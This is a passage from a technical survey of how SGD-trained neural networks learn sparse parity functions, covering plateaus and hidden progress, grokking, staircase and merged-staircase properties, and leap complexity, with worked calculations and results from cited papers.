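After finding the relevant bits, the network must still compute their parity. Barak and colleagues prove that SGD can do both for two-layer ReLU networks with ±1 initial weights and an even k. Their proof uses one large first step, which replaces the initial hidden weights with a scaled copy of the gradient. The relevant weights then have size about 1/(2k), and the irrelevant ones are smaller by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1). The contributions of the irrelevant bits mostly cancel, so each hidden unit now depends almost entirely on the relevant bits.

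The parity depends only on the sum of the relevant bits, so the proof uses the units whose k relevant weights all have the same suitable sign, with biases spread over a range of thresholds. A random unit has the right signs with a probability of order 2^(−k), so the theorem requires a width of a little over k·2ᵏ, which does not depend on n. After the first step, SGD trains only the output weights. This problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima, and a standard theorem guarantees that SGD solves it.

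At these widths, SGD has to move the hidden weights to learn the parity. If they stayed close to their initial values, training would only choose a weighted sum of fixed features, one for each parameter. Barak and colleagues prove that fitting every k-sparse parity this way requires either a very large number of features or very large weights on them. A network with 10 hidden units and 50 inputs has only 520 parameters, while there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits.

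### Why the plateau ends suddenly

The proof with one large step explains where the signal comes from, but training in that setting has no plateau. To study one, Barak and colleagues simplified the PolyNet. Their disjoint-PolyNet splits the n bits into k equal blocks, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. The target is a parity with exactly one relevant bit in each block.

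Under the same correlation loss, the gradient for a weight in the first block is minus the average of the product of the label, that weight's input bit and the other k − 1 sums. Multiplying out the sums gives terms that are products of weights and bits, and a term averages to zero unless each bit appears in it an even number of times. The label contains one relevant bit from each block, so a term survives only if the weight's own input bit is relevant and every other sum supplies its relevant bit. The gradient for a relevant weight is therefore minus the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, and for an irrelevant weight it is zero.

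If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights stay equal to each other. Call their common value u. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, it obeys

u′ = u^(k−1)

Each relevant weight grows at a rate set by the others, so growth speeds up as it goes. For k ≥ 3, dividing both sides by u^(k−1) and integrating gives

u(t) = (1 − (k − 2)t)^(−1/(k−2))

which rises slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 1/(k − 2).

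Accuracy improves well after u starts to grow. Each block's sum is u times the relevant bit, plus n/k − 1 irrelevant bits with weight 1. The irrelevant bits typically add up to about √(n/k) in magnitude, so while u is much smaller than this, the sign of the sum is close to random. The product of k such signs is even closer to random.

With four blocks of 100 bits, the error stays above 49% until u passes 5, when it drops from 49.5% to 47.9%. By then, 96% of the time until u becomes infinite has passed, since 1/u² = 1 − 2t when k = 4. During the remaining 4%, u passes 99. From then on, the relevant bit in each block always outweighs the others combined, so the error is exactly zero.

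For k ≥ 3, the general theorem shows that the error is at least 49% for a fraction 1 − O((n/k)^(1−k/2)) of the time it takes to reach zero error. This fraction approaches 100% as the blocks get longer, but slowly for small k. With three blocks of 100 bits, the same calculation gives only about 67%. If the initial weights are random, the result covers the half of starts in which the product of the relevant weights is positive.

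This model has no sampling noise, so random search cannot explain its plateau. The relevant weights grow throughout, but the error rate barely changes until late. Barak and colleagues also prove a version for real batches of any size, even a single example, in which SGD needs about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps with a suitable learning-rate schedule. The architecture makes the task easier by building in the fact that each block contains exactly one relevant bit.

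### Measuring progress during the plateau

If ordinary networks behave like this, some quantity computed from their weights should change steadily while accuracy is flat. Barak and colleagues call any quantity that helps predict the remaining training time a progress measure. This definition is loose enough to include the number of sets tried so far by a program that tries candidate sets in a fixed order. Finding a progress measure therefore rules out a memoryless search, but, as they point out, it does not prove that the Fourier gap is responsible.

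The simplest measure of progress is the weights. In a network with a single sine unit, the weights on the relevant bits drift away from the others during the plateau, and the loss starts to fall once they are larger than all the irrelevant weights. The largest change in any weight since the start of training can capture much of this. A weight that receives a small consistent push and a lot of sampling noise moves like a biased random walk. After t steps, the push has contributed an amount proportional to t and the noise an amount proportional to √t, so the push eventually outweighs the noise. In the experiments, the largest weight change grew in a way clearly different from pure noise well before accuracy improved.

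They also tracked the Fourier gap during training by averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs. For the sine unit, the gap started positive but somewhat smaller than for a majority function, then grew in the ten runs they show. The theorem for two-layer networks does not predict this increase, because it relies on the gradient at the initial weights. The increase resembles the behavior of the disjoint-PolyNet, where larger relevant weights produce larger gradients.

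Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether a half-trained network contains information another network can use. They trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on a parity of 6 out of 100 bits, and its accuracy jumped between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. They then trained a 100-unit network on the large network's outputs, using a copy saved partway through training for the first million steps and the final copy after that. The small network reached 100% accuracy when the intermediate copy came from the middle of the jump, at 10.2 million steps, but copies from the beginning or end of the jump did not help.

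In the middle of the jump, the large network's output was correlated with each of the six relevant bits separately. A finished parity has no such correlations, which is why the perfect final network was the worse teacher. The copy from 9.7 million steps also failed as a teacher, because its outputs still contained too little information about the relevant bits for a student to use. Any progress the large network had made by then was in its weights.

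In other tasks, the choice of metric can hide some of the progress. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) follows Transformers that output 12 bits in a parity task and measures how often all 12 are right. Accuracy on single bits rises well before this stricter score reaches 80%. The k-sparse parity problem has only one output bit, and accuracy on that bit does stay near chance.

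### Grokking on small data sets

On fresh data, training loss and test loss stay flat together, but they can differ when SGD reuses a fixed set of examples. Barak and colleagues trained networks with 100 ReLU units on fixed sets of different sizes, using weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With many examples, accuracy on training and test data rose together. With too few, the network never learned the parity. At sizes in between, they saw grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. More weight decay allowed networks to generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped them from learning anything.

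In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked inside networks during this delay. They trained networks with 1,000 ReLU units on 1,000 examples of a parity of 3 out of 40 bits. To find the units that mattered, they removed units one at a time, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, as long as the network's predictions stayed the same.

Before the network generalised, a large part of it was needed to reproduce its predictions. Afterwards, 6 units were enough in three runs and 8 in the other two. These units had not stood out for most of training. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, their weights began to grow rapidly while those of the other units shrank, and soon they alone determined the output. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well.

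The group sizes match two known ways of computing a three-bit parity, one with 8 units and one with 6. A solution with 4 units also exists, but none of the five runs found it, so training did not end at the smallest available solution. With so few runs, this is only suggestive. The weights grow just before the jump, and the researchers think this growth likely produces it, but they did not intervene on the weights to check.

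In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) intervened on weight decay in 24 runs of the same sparse-parity set-up, all of which showed a clear plateau. At many points along the plateau, they copied the full training state, briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and recorded when the copy generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to when the copy generalised. Later in the plateau, stronger increases led to earlier generalisation and stronger decreases to later generalisation. This order appeared while test accuracy was still at chance, so the network's state had changed in a way that accuracy did not show.

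The late interventions affected when the network generalised more than which solution it reached. Lin and Wang compared each altered run with the original once both had generalised, measuring the test loss along the straight line between their weights. Early interventions often left a barrier of high loss between the two runs, but after late ones the barrier had almost disappeared. By the time of the late interventions, the run seems to have settled on one region of solutions, even though its test accuracy was no better than guessing.

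Weight decay also affects how large the weights are when the network groks. In the sparse-parity experiments of *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), varying the learning rate over a fourfold range changed the time to grokking about fourfold, but changed the overall size of the weights at grokking by only about 3%. Changing the weight decay did shift that size. The learning rate thus mostly determines how fast the network reaches it.

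None of this is a general theory of the delay. Lin and Wang took progress measures from earlier work and tried them on another task, deciding whether two integers are both even or both odd. One measure moved only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the test loss, in runs that lasted thousands of epochs, and another levelled off early in training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), which solves a simpler model of grokking exactly, lists ReLU networks on sparse parity as a natural next step. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes that the proofs of hidden progress on sparse parity are for training on fresh data.

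### Where the theorems and the experiments differ

Even on fresh data, the theorem for two-layer networks covers only initial weights of ±1, because the exact formulas for the majority function apply only to those weights. The experiments also succeeded with Gaussian and uniform weights. Barak and colleagues computed the gap for such weights with n = 15 and found that a fair share of random draws gave a gap comparable to the majority function's. For this calculation they used a looser definition of the gap, under which the gradient may identify only one relevant bit instead of all k.

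A proof would need a lower bound on the coefficients for relevant bits, but mathematicians know much less about such lower bounds than about upper bounds. Shoshani and Shamir's result for Gaussian weights is an upper bound, so it does not provide the lower bound the proof needs.

The theorem and the experiments differ more in batch size. The theorem uses batches of order nᵏ, which for n = 51 and k = 4 is nearly 7 million examples per step, whereas the experiments worked even with one example per step. According to Kou and colleagues, the theorem's full procedure uses about n^(k+1) examples, and their sign-based method uses fewer by a factor of n². But their method still needs ±1 initial weights and batches of about n^(k−1) examples. For k = 2, they credit a 2023 paper by Margalit Glasgow with proving that SGD trains a narrow ReLU network with only n examples, up to logarithmic factors.

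The proof also trains the hidden layer before the output layer, which can miss gradient signals that exist when all layers train together. Barak and colleagues gave an example using three-layer networks with the activation z². The first layer's gradient is exactly zero on any parity of more than two bits if that layer is trained separately. When they trained all layers at once, the networks learned parities of up to four bits within 20,000 steps in all ten runs, for n up to 30. The later layers change how the output depends on the first layer, which gives the first layer's gradient a component that depends on the target.

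The last difference is that, with a constant learning rate, the power law for training time holds only for small n. At larger n, the exponent increases and more runs fail to finish within 100,000 steps. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights move too soon. A small signal takes many batches to detect, and if the weights drift before then, later gradients are computed at a different point, where the signal may be weaker. One large batch avoids this because the weights don't move until the gradient has been averaged over all the examples. But drift can also help, since the sine unit's gap grew as its weights moved. No one has proved which effect is stronger as n grows for two-layer networks trained with small batches.

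## Staircase functions and learning one bit at a time

A parity is much easier to learn when the target also contains some of the parity's smaller parts. Take three relevant bits among n, and compare the parity x₁x₂x₃ with the function

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A network that fits f has to learn the same parity and two other terms. SGD still needs far fewer examples for f than for the parity alone, because the shorter terms reveal the relevant bits one at a time.

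The saving is easiest to count for a learner that tests parities by their correlation with the label. If the label is the parity alone and n = 50, the learner may have to test all 19,600 triples, because a triple that is only partly right has zero correlation. With f, it can test the 50 single bits first, and only x₁ has a nonzero correlation. It then tests the products of x₁ with each of the other 49 bits and finds x₁x₂, and another 48 tests reveal x₁x₂x₃. That makes at most 147 tests. For a function of ten such terms on 30 bits, the learner needs at most 255 tests, compared with about 30 million for the ten-bit parity alone. The gradient has much the same effect in a network, although nobody programs the network to search in this order.

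### The gradient on each weight

Consider one hidden unit, a·σ(w·x), with all its weights w at zero, and use the correlation loss from the previous section. Gradient descent then pushes each weight wᵢ at a rate of

a × average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The label y is f(x), which takes the values ±1 and ±3. Multiplying it by each relevant bit gives

y·x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃

y·x₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃

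y·x₃ = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

A term on the right contributes to the push only if the unit already has a nonzero weight on every bit in that term. If one of those weights is zero, σ′(w·x) does not depend on that bit, so the bit's two values cancel in the average.

At the start, only the constant 1 in the first line contributes, so only w₁ moves. Once w₁ is nonzero, the x₁ in the second line, which comes from the target's middle term, x₁x₂, begins to move w₂. Once w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, the x₁x₂ in the third line, which comes from the target's last term, moves w₃.

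The activation σ(z) = eᶻ makes the averages easy to calculate exactly, because it turns the sum w·x into a product with one factor per bit. With a = 1, the pushes are:

| weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | push on w₁ | push on w₂ | push on w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.86 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

In actual training, the weights grow at the same time but at very different rates. After a short time t, they are approximately t, t²/2 and t⁴/8. At t = 0.2, they are about 0.2, 0.02 and 0.0002. The weight on an irrelevant bit such as x₄ stays at zero because every term of y·x₄ contains x₄.

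If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the three products are x₂x₃, x₁x₃ and x₁x₂. Each gives a push only if two weights are nonzero, so a unit whose weights all start at zero never moves. Random starting weights of typical size 1/√n give a push of order 1/n, or 0.0001 for n = 10,000. Under f, the first push is close to 1 however large n is.

Learning f still takes more examples as n grows, because all n weights have sampling noise. Averaging over m examples leaves an error of order 1/√m in each weight, and n such errors add up to about √(n/m) in the sum w·x. A number of examples proportional to n keeps this total error small.

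Under the square loss, the network's error replaces y in these formulas. Each of the three terms contributes 1 to the average squared error, so this average starts at 3 if the network initially outputs zero, and falls by 1 each time the network finishes learning a term.

### Staircases in deep networks

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues named this structure in *The staircase property* (2021). A function has the staircase property if each of its terms with two or more bits contains another of its terms with exactly one bit fewer. The nonzero coefficients must also lie between 1/M and M in absolute value, for some bound M, so that none is too small to detect.

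They prove that a deep network can learn every such function in time polynomial in n, M and the number of terms. The network has n layers, each with sparse random connections from the input bits and the previous layer. Each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, and the network's output is the sum of all the units. Such a unit can multiply two features, since (u + v)²/2 − 1 = uv when u and v are ±1.

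Training proceeds layer by layer and, within a layer, one unit at a time, with all other weights frozen. For the target f, most units stay at zero. For example, a unit connected to x₂ and the constant input could learn x₂, but x₂ is uncorrelated with f, so this would not lower the loss. The first unit connected to x₁ and the constant learns x₁. A later unit connected to that one and to x₂ learns x₁x₂, and a third combines x₁x₂ with x₃ to learn x₁x₂x₃. The connections are so sparse that, with high probability, no unit has more than two active inputs, which keeps the analysis manageable.

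The algorithm is far from ordinary training, since it also perturbs each unit's weights before training them and deletes the small weights afterwards. The time bound is formally polynomial, but it grows as the 2,394th power of a quantity that includes the width, and the width is itself a 24th power.

In experiments with a more standard set-up, Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU ResNet with 5 layers of width 40 on inputs of n = 30 bits. Each layer of a ResNet adds its result to its input. With plain SGD, the network learned the ten-step staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ to almost zero error. The same network with the same settings made no progress on the parity x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ alone. During training on the staircase, the Fourier coefficients of the network's output rose in order, from the one-bit term to the ten-bit term.

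They repeated the comparison on a fixed set of 60,000 examples with batches of 20, and scaled the staircase so that both targets had the same average square. The result was the same, so neither fresh data nor the staircase's larger values explain the difference. The result also held for a five-step staircase on 100 Gaussian inputs. A "double staircase", whose two branches of seven steps share only x₁, was also learnable.

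The lower steps may matter more than the upper ones. Suppose a staircase is missing its bottom steps, but its top term is the parity of all n bits. An SQ learner knows this top term without searching, so it can test the n parities that leave out one bit and continue downwards. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on networks with symmetric random starting weights cannot do this when many steps are missing. If so, these networks are strictly weaker than SQ learners.

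### Merging several chains

In the three-bit calculation, a term pushes the weight on a new bit once the unit has weights on all the term's other bits. Those weights can come from one chain of terms or from several. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) therefore relaxes the condition. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered S₁, S₂, …, S_m so that each S_i contains at most one bit that isn't in any earlier set.

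The test for a function starts with an empty list of known bits. Each step accepts a term with at most one unknown bit and adds that bit, if there is one, to the list. The function passes if the test eventually accepts every term.

| function | staircase property (2021) | merged-staircase property |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | yes |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | no | yes |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ | no | yes |
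| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | no | no |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | no | no |

The second function fails the older test because it has no three-bit term below its four-bit term. It passes the new one because the single-bit terms have already revealed all four bits. The fourth function fails the new test because x₃x₄ adds two unknown bits. The fifth also fails because, once x₁ is known, x₁x₂x₃ still has two unknown bits and x₁x₂x₃x₄ has three.

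### The mean-field theorem

Abbe and colleagues prove that a wide two-layer network learns a target from a number of examples proportional to n almost exactly when the target has this property. The target is a fixed function of k bits at unknown positions among n, and n grows while k stays the same. "Proportional to n" means that for every error ε > 0 there is a constant C, which may depend on the function and on ε but not on n, such that C·n fresh examples are enough to reach error ε with probability at least 9/10, wherever the relevant bits are.

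The theorem applies in the mean-field regime, where the network's output is the average of its hidden units and each step of SGD is small. With many units, the distribution of their weights follows a smooth, predictable path. The starting weights have a typical size of 1/√n, so those on the relevant bits shrink to zero as n grows, while the n − k irrelevant bits together add a roughly Gaussian random number to each unit's input. In the limit, training becomes a problem on k bits in which every relevant weight starts at exactly zero, as in the three-bit calculation.

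In this limit, training gets stuck if the target lacks the merged-staircase property. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, w₂ changes at a rate proportional to w₃, and w₃ changes at a rate proportional to w₂. Both start at zero, so both stay there. In general, let u be the size of the largest weight on any bit that the test above never reaches. Then u grows at a rate of at most K(1 + t)²u for some constant K, so if it starts at zero, it stays at zero. The squared error never falls below the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms containing these bits, which is 1 in this example. No learning-rate schedule or weight decay changes this. For a finite n, the weights start slightly away from zero and SGD can eventually escape, but the number of examples it needs grows faster than n.

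The positive half of the theorem covers almost every choice of coefficients on a set of terms with the merged-staircase property. Training in the proof has two stages. The first trains the hidden layer for a short time t with the output weights fixed. Units with different output weights a end up with different hidden weights, which are approximately a·t, a²t²/2 and a⁴t⁴/8 in the three-bit example. The second stage freezes the hidden layer and trains the output layer by linear regression, which succeeds if the hidden units are varied enough to fit any function of the k bits.

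The main proof uses an unusual activation that equals the polynomial (1 + z)^L near zero, with L = 2^(8k), so for three relevant bits its degree there is almost 17 million. The result extends to almost every polynomial activation of the same degree and, with a technical caveat, to other smooth activations. For a single chain such as f, it holds for any nonzero coefficients and any sufficiently smooth activation whose value and first k derivatives at zero are all nonzero.

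In a simulation closer to practice, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together on a four-step staircase, with 100 input bits, 100 sigmoid units and batches of 150. SGD closely followed the predicted path and learned the terms in order of size.

### Symmetric exceptions

The word "almost" excludes targets with too much symmetry. An example is

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

which has the merged-staircase property. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ at the same time leaves the function unchanged. The limiting dynamics preserve this symmetry, so every hidden unit has w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄ throughout training. A network of such units must give the same coefficient to x₁x₃, x₂x₃, x₁x₄ and x₂x₄, whereas the target's coefficients on these terms are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The best compromise is ½ for all four, which leaves a squared error of 1 out of an initial 4.

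Symmetry does not always prevent learning. The function x₁ + x₂ is symmetric but causes no difficulty. The effect of symmetry is less clear for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. Units with equal weights could represent this function, but in a simulation with one particular activation and starting distribution, the network did not learn it. The network did learn the function when Abbe and colleagues changed the coefficients on x₂ and x₃ to 0.99 and 1.01.

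Exactly symmetric targets have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution, but people often choose symmetric functions on purpose. The theorem also gives no upper bound on the constant C for nearly symmetric targets.

### Why fixed features do worse

Kernel methods and networks whose hidden weights barely move both fit a weighted sum of features that do not depend on the labels, so learning the shorter terms of a staircase does not help them learn the longer ones.

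The reason is a counting argument like the one for gradients. With m examples, a kernel method's solution is always a combination of at most m functions that do not depend on the labels. For n = 1,000, there are about 166 million possible three-bit parities, all uncorrelated with each other. On average, a combination of m functions can capture at most m/(166 million) of each parity's squared size. Capturing half of the last term of f, or half of the parity x₁x₂x₃ on its own, therefore takes about 83 million examples.

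Abbe and colleagues prove that any kernel method needs on the order of nᵏ examples to learn a target with a k-bit term. SGD on a neural network can learn a staircase from a constant times n examples. If k grows slowly enough with n, the number of examples the network needs stays polynomial in n, while the number a kernel method needs does not.

### Necessity from symmetry

The mean-field theorem leaves open whether a deeper or differently scaled network could learn functions that lack the property. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) shows that the property is necessary much more widely. The proof uses only the symmetry that makes all parities of the same size equally hard, which is that training treats all input bits alike when the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. This symmetry holds for fully connected networks of any depth,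 and for ResNets if the first layer also treats all bits alike.

Suppose a network training on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has already learned x₁. Because training treats the other bits alike, a procedure that finds the pair {2, 3} would find any other pair equally well. It therefore has to work for about n²/2 possible targets, and the gradient has only a small correlation with a typical one.

The theorem applies to gradient descent on the population loss with limited gradient size and Gaussian noise at every step. If the target lacks the merged-staircase property, reaching a small enough error with constant probability takes at least on the order of n² steps, provided the step size, gradient limit and noise level do not depend on n. For n = 1,000, that is a constant times a million steps. Cutting the noise by a factor of 10 lowers the bound by a factor of 100, so the theorem requires far fewer steps when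 the gradient is very precise.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that added noise can itself make training harder and that real data rarely have the exact symmetry the proof requires of the inputs. The result is also purely negative, so it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a function with the property.

### What depth adds

Abbe and Boix-Adserà also characterise which functions of n bits a fully connected network can learn to predict slightly better than by always outputting zero, given polynomial resources and symmetric starting weights. The function needs a non-negligible coefficient on a set containing either a bounded number of bits or all but a bounded number. Two layers are enough to learn any such function to this low standard, so adding more layers does not expand the class.

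Depth seems to help with long staircases. For two-layer networks, the proof technique of Abbe and colleagues requires a number of examples that grows as e^(e^k), where k is the number of relevant bits. They conjecture that two-layer networks always need exponentially many examples in k. The 2021 deep network avoids this because each layer can build on products that earlier layers computed.

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, take this further with hierarchical staircase functions. Each new term may be a product of up to D terms or single bits that the network already has, where D is a constant. The number of bits in a term can therefore double at every layer. For n = 8, their main example has three levels:

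- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The target is a weighted sum of all three, with weights chosen so that each level contributes equally to the total squared size. For n = 1,024, ten levels are enough to reach the parity of all the bits. The mean-field theorem does not cover this function, because it lacks the merged-staircase property (its first terms introduce two bits at once) and depends on every input bit.

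Their deep network learns such functions from a polynomial number of examples. Each layer forms all products of at most D of its inputs, which are the original bits and the terms found so far. For n = 1,024 and D = 2, that is about 2.1 million candidates per layer, compared with 2^1024 possible parities. Training fits one weight at a time on fresh examples and discards the small weights. If two candidates represent the same parity, the weight trained first fits the signal and the other stays near zero, so duplicates do not accumulate.

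Ren and colleagues also prove that networks with a constant number of layers cannot approximate the largest versions of this example. Such networks have a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ for a target of size 1. The proof approximates the shallow network by a polynomial of degree well below √n, while at least a third of the target's squared size lies in terms that involve √n or more bits.

The lower bound requires smooth activations and tightly limited weight matrices. With one hidden layer, the factor by which the weight matrix can stretch its input must grow more slowly than n^(1/512). The theorem therefore separates deep networks only from shallow ones that meet these conditions, so it doesn't conflict with the fact that a two-layer ReLU network can represent any parity.

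In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) study a related problem with Gaussian inputs instead of bits. Their targets first compute n^ε hidden features, each a random quadratic function of the n inputs, and then combine them in another quadratic function. These targets have degree 4, so a kernel method needs around n⁴ examples. A method that recovers the hidden features first should need only about n^(2+ε). For 100 inputs and 10 hidden features, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants.

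The evidence for the smaller number is partly heuristic. Instead of training a network by gradient descent, Tabanelli and colleagues estimate the hidden features from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that averages products of quadratic input features, weighted by the labels. They then compute a similar matrix from the estimated hidden features and use it directly as their estimate of the second quadratic function. They prove bounds on parts of this procedure for ε below ⅓, but the recovery of the hidden features rests on a conjecture. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs and ε = ½, which is outside the proven range, the error fell when the number of examples was near the predicted value.

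### Other inputs and joint training

Apart from this Gaussian case, all the theorems assume independent bits that are equally likely to be +1 or −1. This assumption affects which functions count as staircases. If each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, its mean is ½, and the natural variables are zᵢ = xᵢ − ½. Substituting xᵢ = zᵢ + ½ into the parity x₁x₂x₃ and multiplying out gives z₁z₂z₃ plus every smaller product of the zᵢ, so a bare parity on such inputs is a staircase. Real inputs usually have biases and correlations, so the terms in a formula do not alone determine how hard the function is to learn.

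The theorems proving that networks can learn functions of bits also assume training in stages, either one layer at a time or one unit or weight at a time, with fresh examples. Ordinary training updates all layers together and usually reuses its data. Both were true of the ResNet that learned a ten-step staircase from 60,000 examples, and no theorem here explains its success.

Training all layers together may even be easier than training them one at a time, though it is harder to analyse. In layer-by-layer training, small errors in the early layers can grow as later layers multiply them together. The 2021 proof prevents this by making each unit rely mainly on the raw input bits, which contain no errors. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that joint training would make this precaution unnecessary, because the early layers could become more accurate while the later ones learn. Ren and colleagues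 also leave the extension to joint gradient training as an open problem.

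## Leap complexity and the waiting time between stages

If a target lacks the merged-staircase property, at some stage SGD has to find two or more new bits at once. It can still learn the target, but it takes longer. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, predict how much longer from a single number, the leap.

The leap of a target is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds to those in earlier terms, when the terms are ordered to make this largest number as small as possible.

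| function | new bits per term, in the best order | leap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

Functions with leap 1 are exactly those with the merged-staircase property.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard fully connected network, trained on one fresh example per step with the square loss, needs about n^max(leap−1, 1) steps to learn a target function, up to logarithmic factors. Each step computes a gradient for n weights per hidden unit, so the total running time grows as n^max(leap, 2). The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows, and it excludes a negligible set of coefficients, such as those with too much symmetry.

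For n = 100 and the parity of six bits, the formula gives n⁵, or 10 billion training steps. Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ to the target lowers the leap from 6 to 3 and the number of steps to about 10,000. A full staircase up to degree six takes about 100 steps. These figures ignore constants, which can be large. A kernel method needs on the order of n⁶ examples for each of the three targets.

### Why larger leaps take longer

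Suppose SGD has learned some terms and now needs L new bits for the next one. A hidden unit already has sizeable weights on the old bits, but its weights on the new bits still have their starting size of about 1/√n. The push on each new weight is then roughly proportional to the product of the other L − 1 new weights. If they all have the same size u, and their signs are such that they grow, then up to a constant

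u′ = u^(L−1)

The disjoint-PolyNet follows the same equation, but its weights start at 1, whereas here they start at 1/√n, which is 0.1 for n = 100. Each additional factor of 0.1 slows the start.

| new bits L | initial growth rate | time for u to grow from 0.1 to 1 | SGD steps, n^max(L−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 9 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 49.5 | 1,000,000 |

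When L is 2 or more, the gradient is zero at u = 0, but the loss still falls by an amount proportional to u^L as the new weights grow together. The point is therefore a saddle, a flat point with a way down. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training slows near one saddle, the loss drops as the network learns a term, and training slows again near the next. A larger L makes the loss flatter around the saddle.

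Sampling noise makes the wait much longer than it would be under the growth equation alone. With learning rate η, T steps of SGD cover a time t = ηT, while the noise moves each weight by about η√T. That movement has to stay below the weight's starting size, 1/√n, or the noise drowns out the weight before the signal can amplify it. Substituting η = t/T into this condition gives T ≥ n·t². For L ≥ 3, the growth time t is of order n^((L−2)/2), so T is of order n^(L−1).

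With two new bits, the weights grow exponentially and escape in time of order log n. A leap of 2 therefore takes longer than a leap of 1 by only logarithmic factors. In the mean-field limit, however, the new weights start at exactly zero and never escape. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved a lower bound of n² steps for functions with a leap of 2, but their bound applies to full gradients with a fixed amount of added noise, so it doesn't conflict with the logarithmic escape time.

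*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the plateaus of networks whose weights all start very small. During a plateau, most hidden units are dormant, meaning they contribute almost nothing to the output. Each dormant unit turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error, while its size grows slowly. When one reaches a size of about 1, it becomes active, and the loss drops as the active units adjust together.

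How long a unit waits depends on its starting size s and on κ, the lowest power of its weights at which its output correlates with the error. The wait ends when the accumulated correlation reaches log(1/s) if κ = 2, or (s^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ is larger. For s = 0.01, this threshold is 4.6 for κ = 2, 99 for κ = 3 and about 5,000 for κ = 4. Kunin and colleagues prove that their description becomes exact as the starting weights approach zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, a very simple class. In other architectures, it matches the timing and size of the loss drops in their experiments.

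### Proofs and simulations of the leap conjecture

The theorems of Abbe and colleagues cover a special case of their conjecture. The inputs are independent Gaussians instead of bits, and the targets are mainly nested sums such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. The network has two layers and a smooth activation, and its hidden layer is trained before its output layer. The procedure also limits the size of the hidden weights, which could otherwise grow without bound because the output layer isn't yet fitting the target.

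Under these conditions, about n^(D−1) steps are enough, where D ≥ 2 is the largest leap. For a single product, stopping training earlier by a suitable logarithmic factor leaves a narrow network with hidden units that are useless for fitting the target.

The proof gives the right total training time but overestimates the plateaus before smaller leaps, because a learning rate small enough for the largest leap slows down the others too. For example, if a target has leaps of 2 and 4, the proof gives about n² steps for the leap of 2, although n should be enough. Changing the learning rate between stages fixes this when the leaps increase in size. In simulations, a constant learning rate already seems to give the shorter waits. Abbe and colleagues suspect that training both layers together controls the noise, but they cannot yet analyse how.

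Their clearest simulation used 100 input bits and the target

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄

which adds 1, 4, 4 and 5 bits in turn. A two-layer network with 300 sigmoid units trained both layers at once. It learned the terms one at a time, taking roughly n steps for the first, n³ for each of the next two and n⁴ for the last. They also trained a five-layer ResNet on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆ with 50, 100, 200 and 400 input bits. As n grew, the plateaus took up more of the run.

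For bits, they also prove a lower bound for correlational statistical query (CSQ) learners, which can obtain only averages of the label times a function of the input. At a fixed tolerance, such a learner needs at least a constant times n^leap queries. This matches the conjectured running time of SGD for leaps of 2 or more, but it doesn't prove the conjecture's lower bound, because SGD on single examples isn't formally a CSQ learner.

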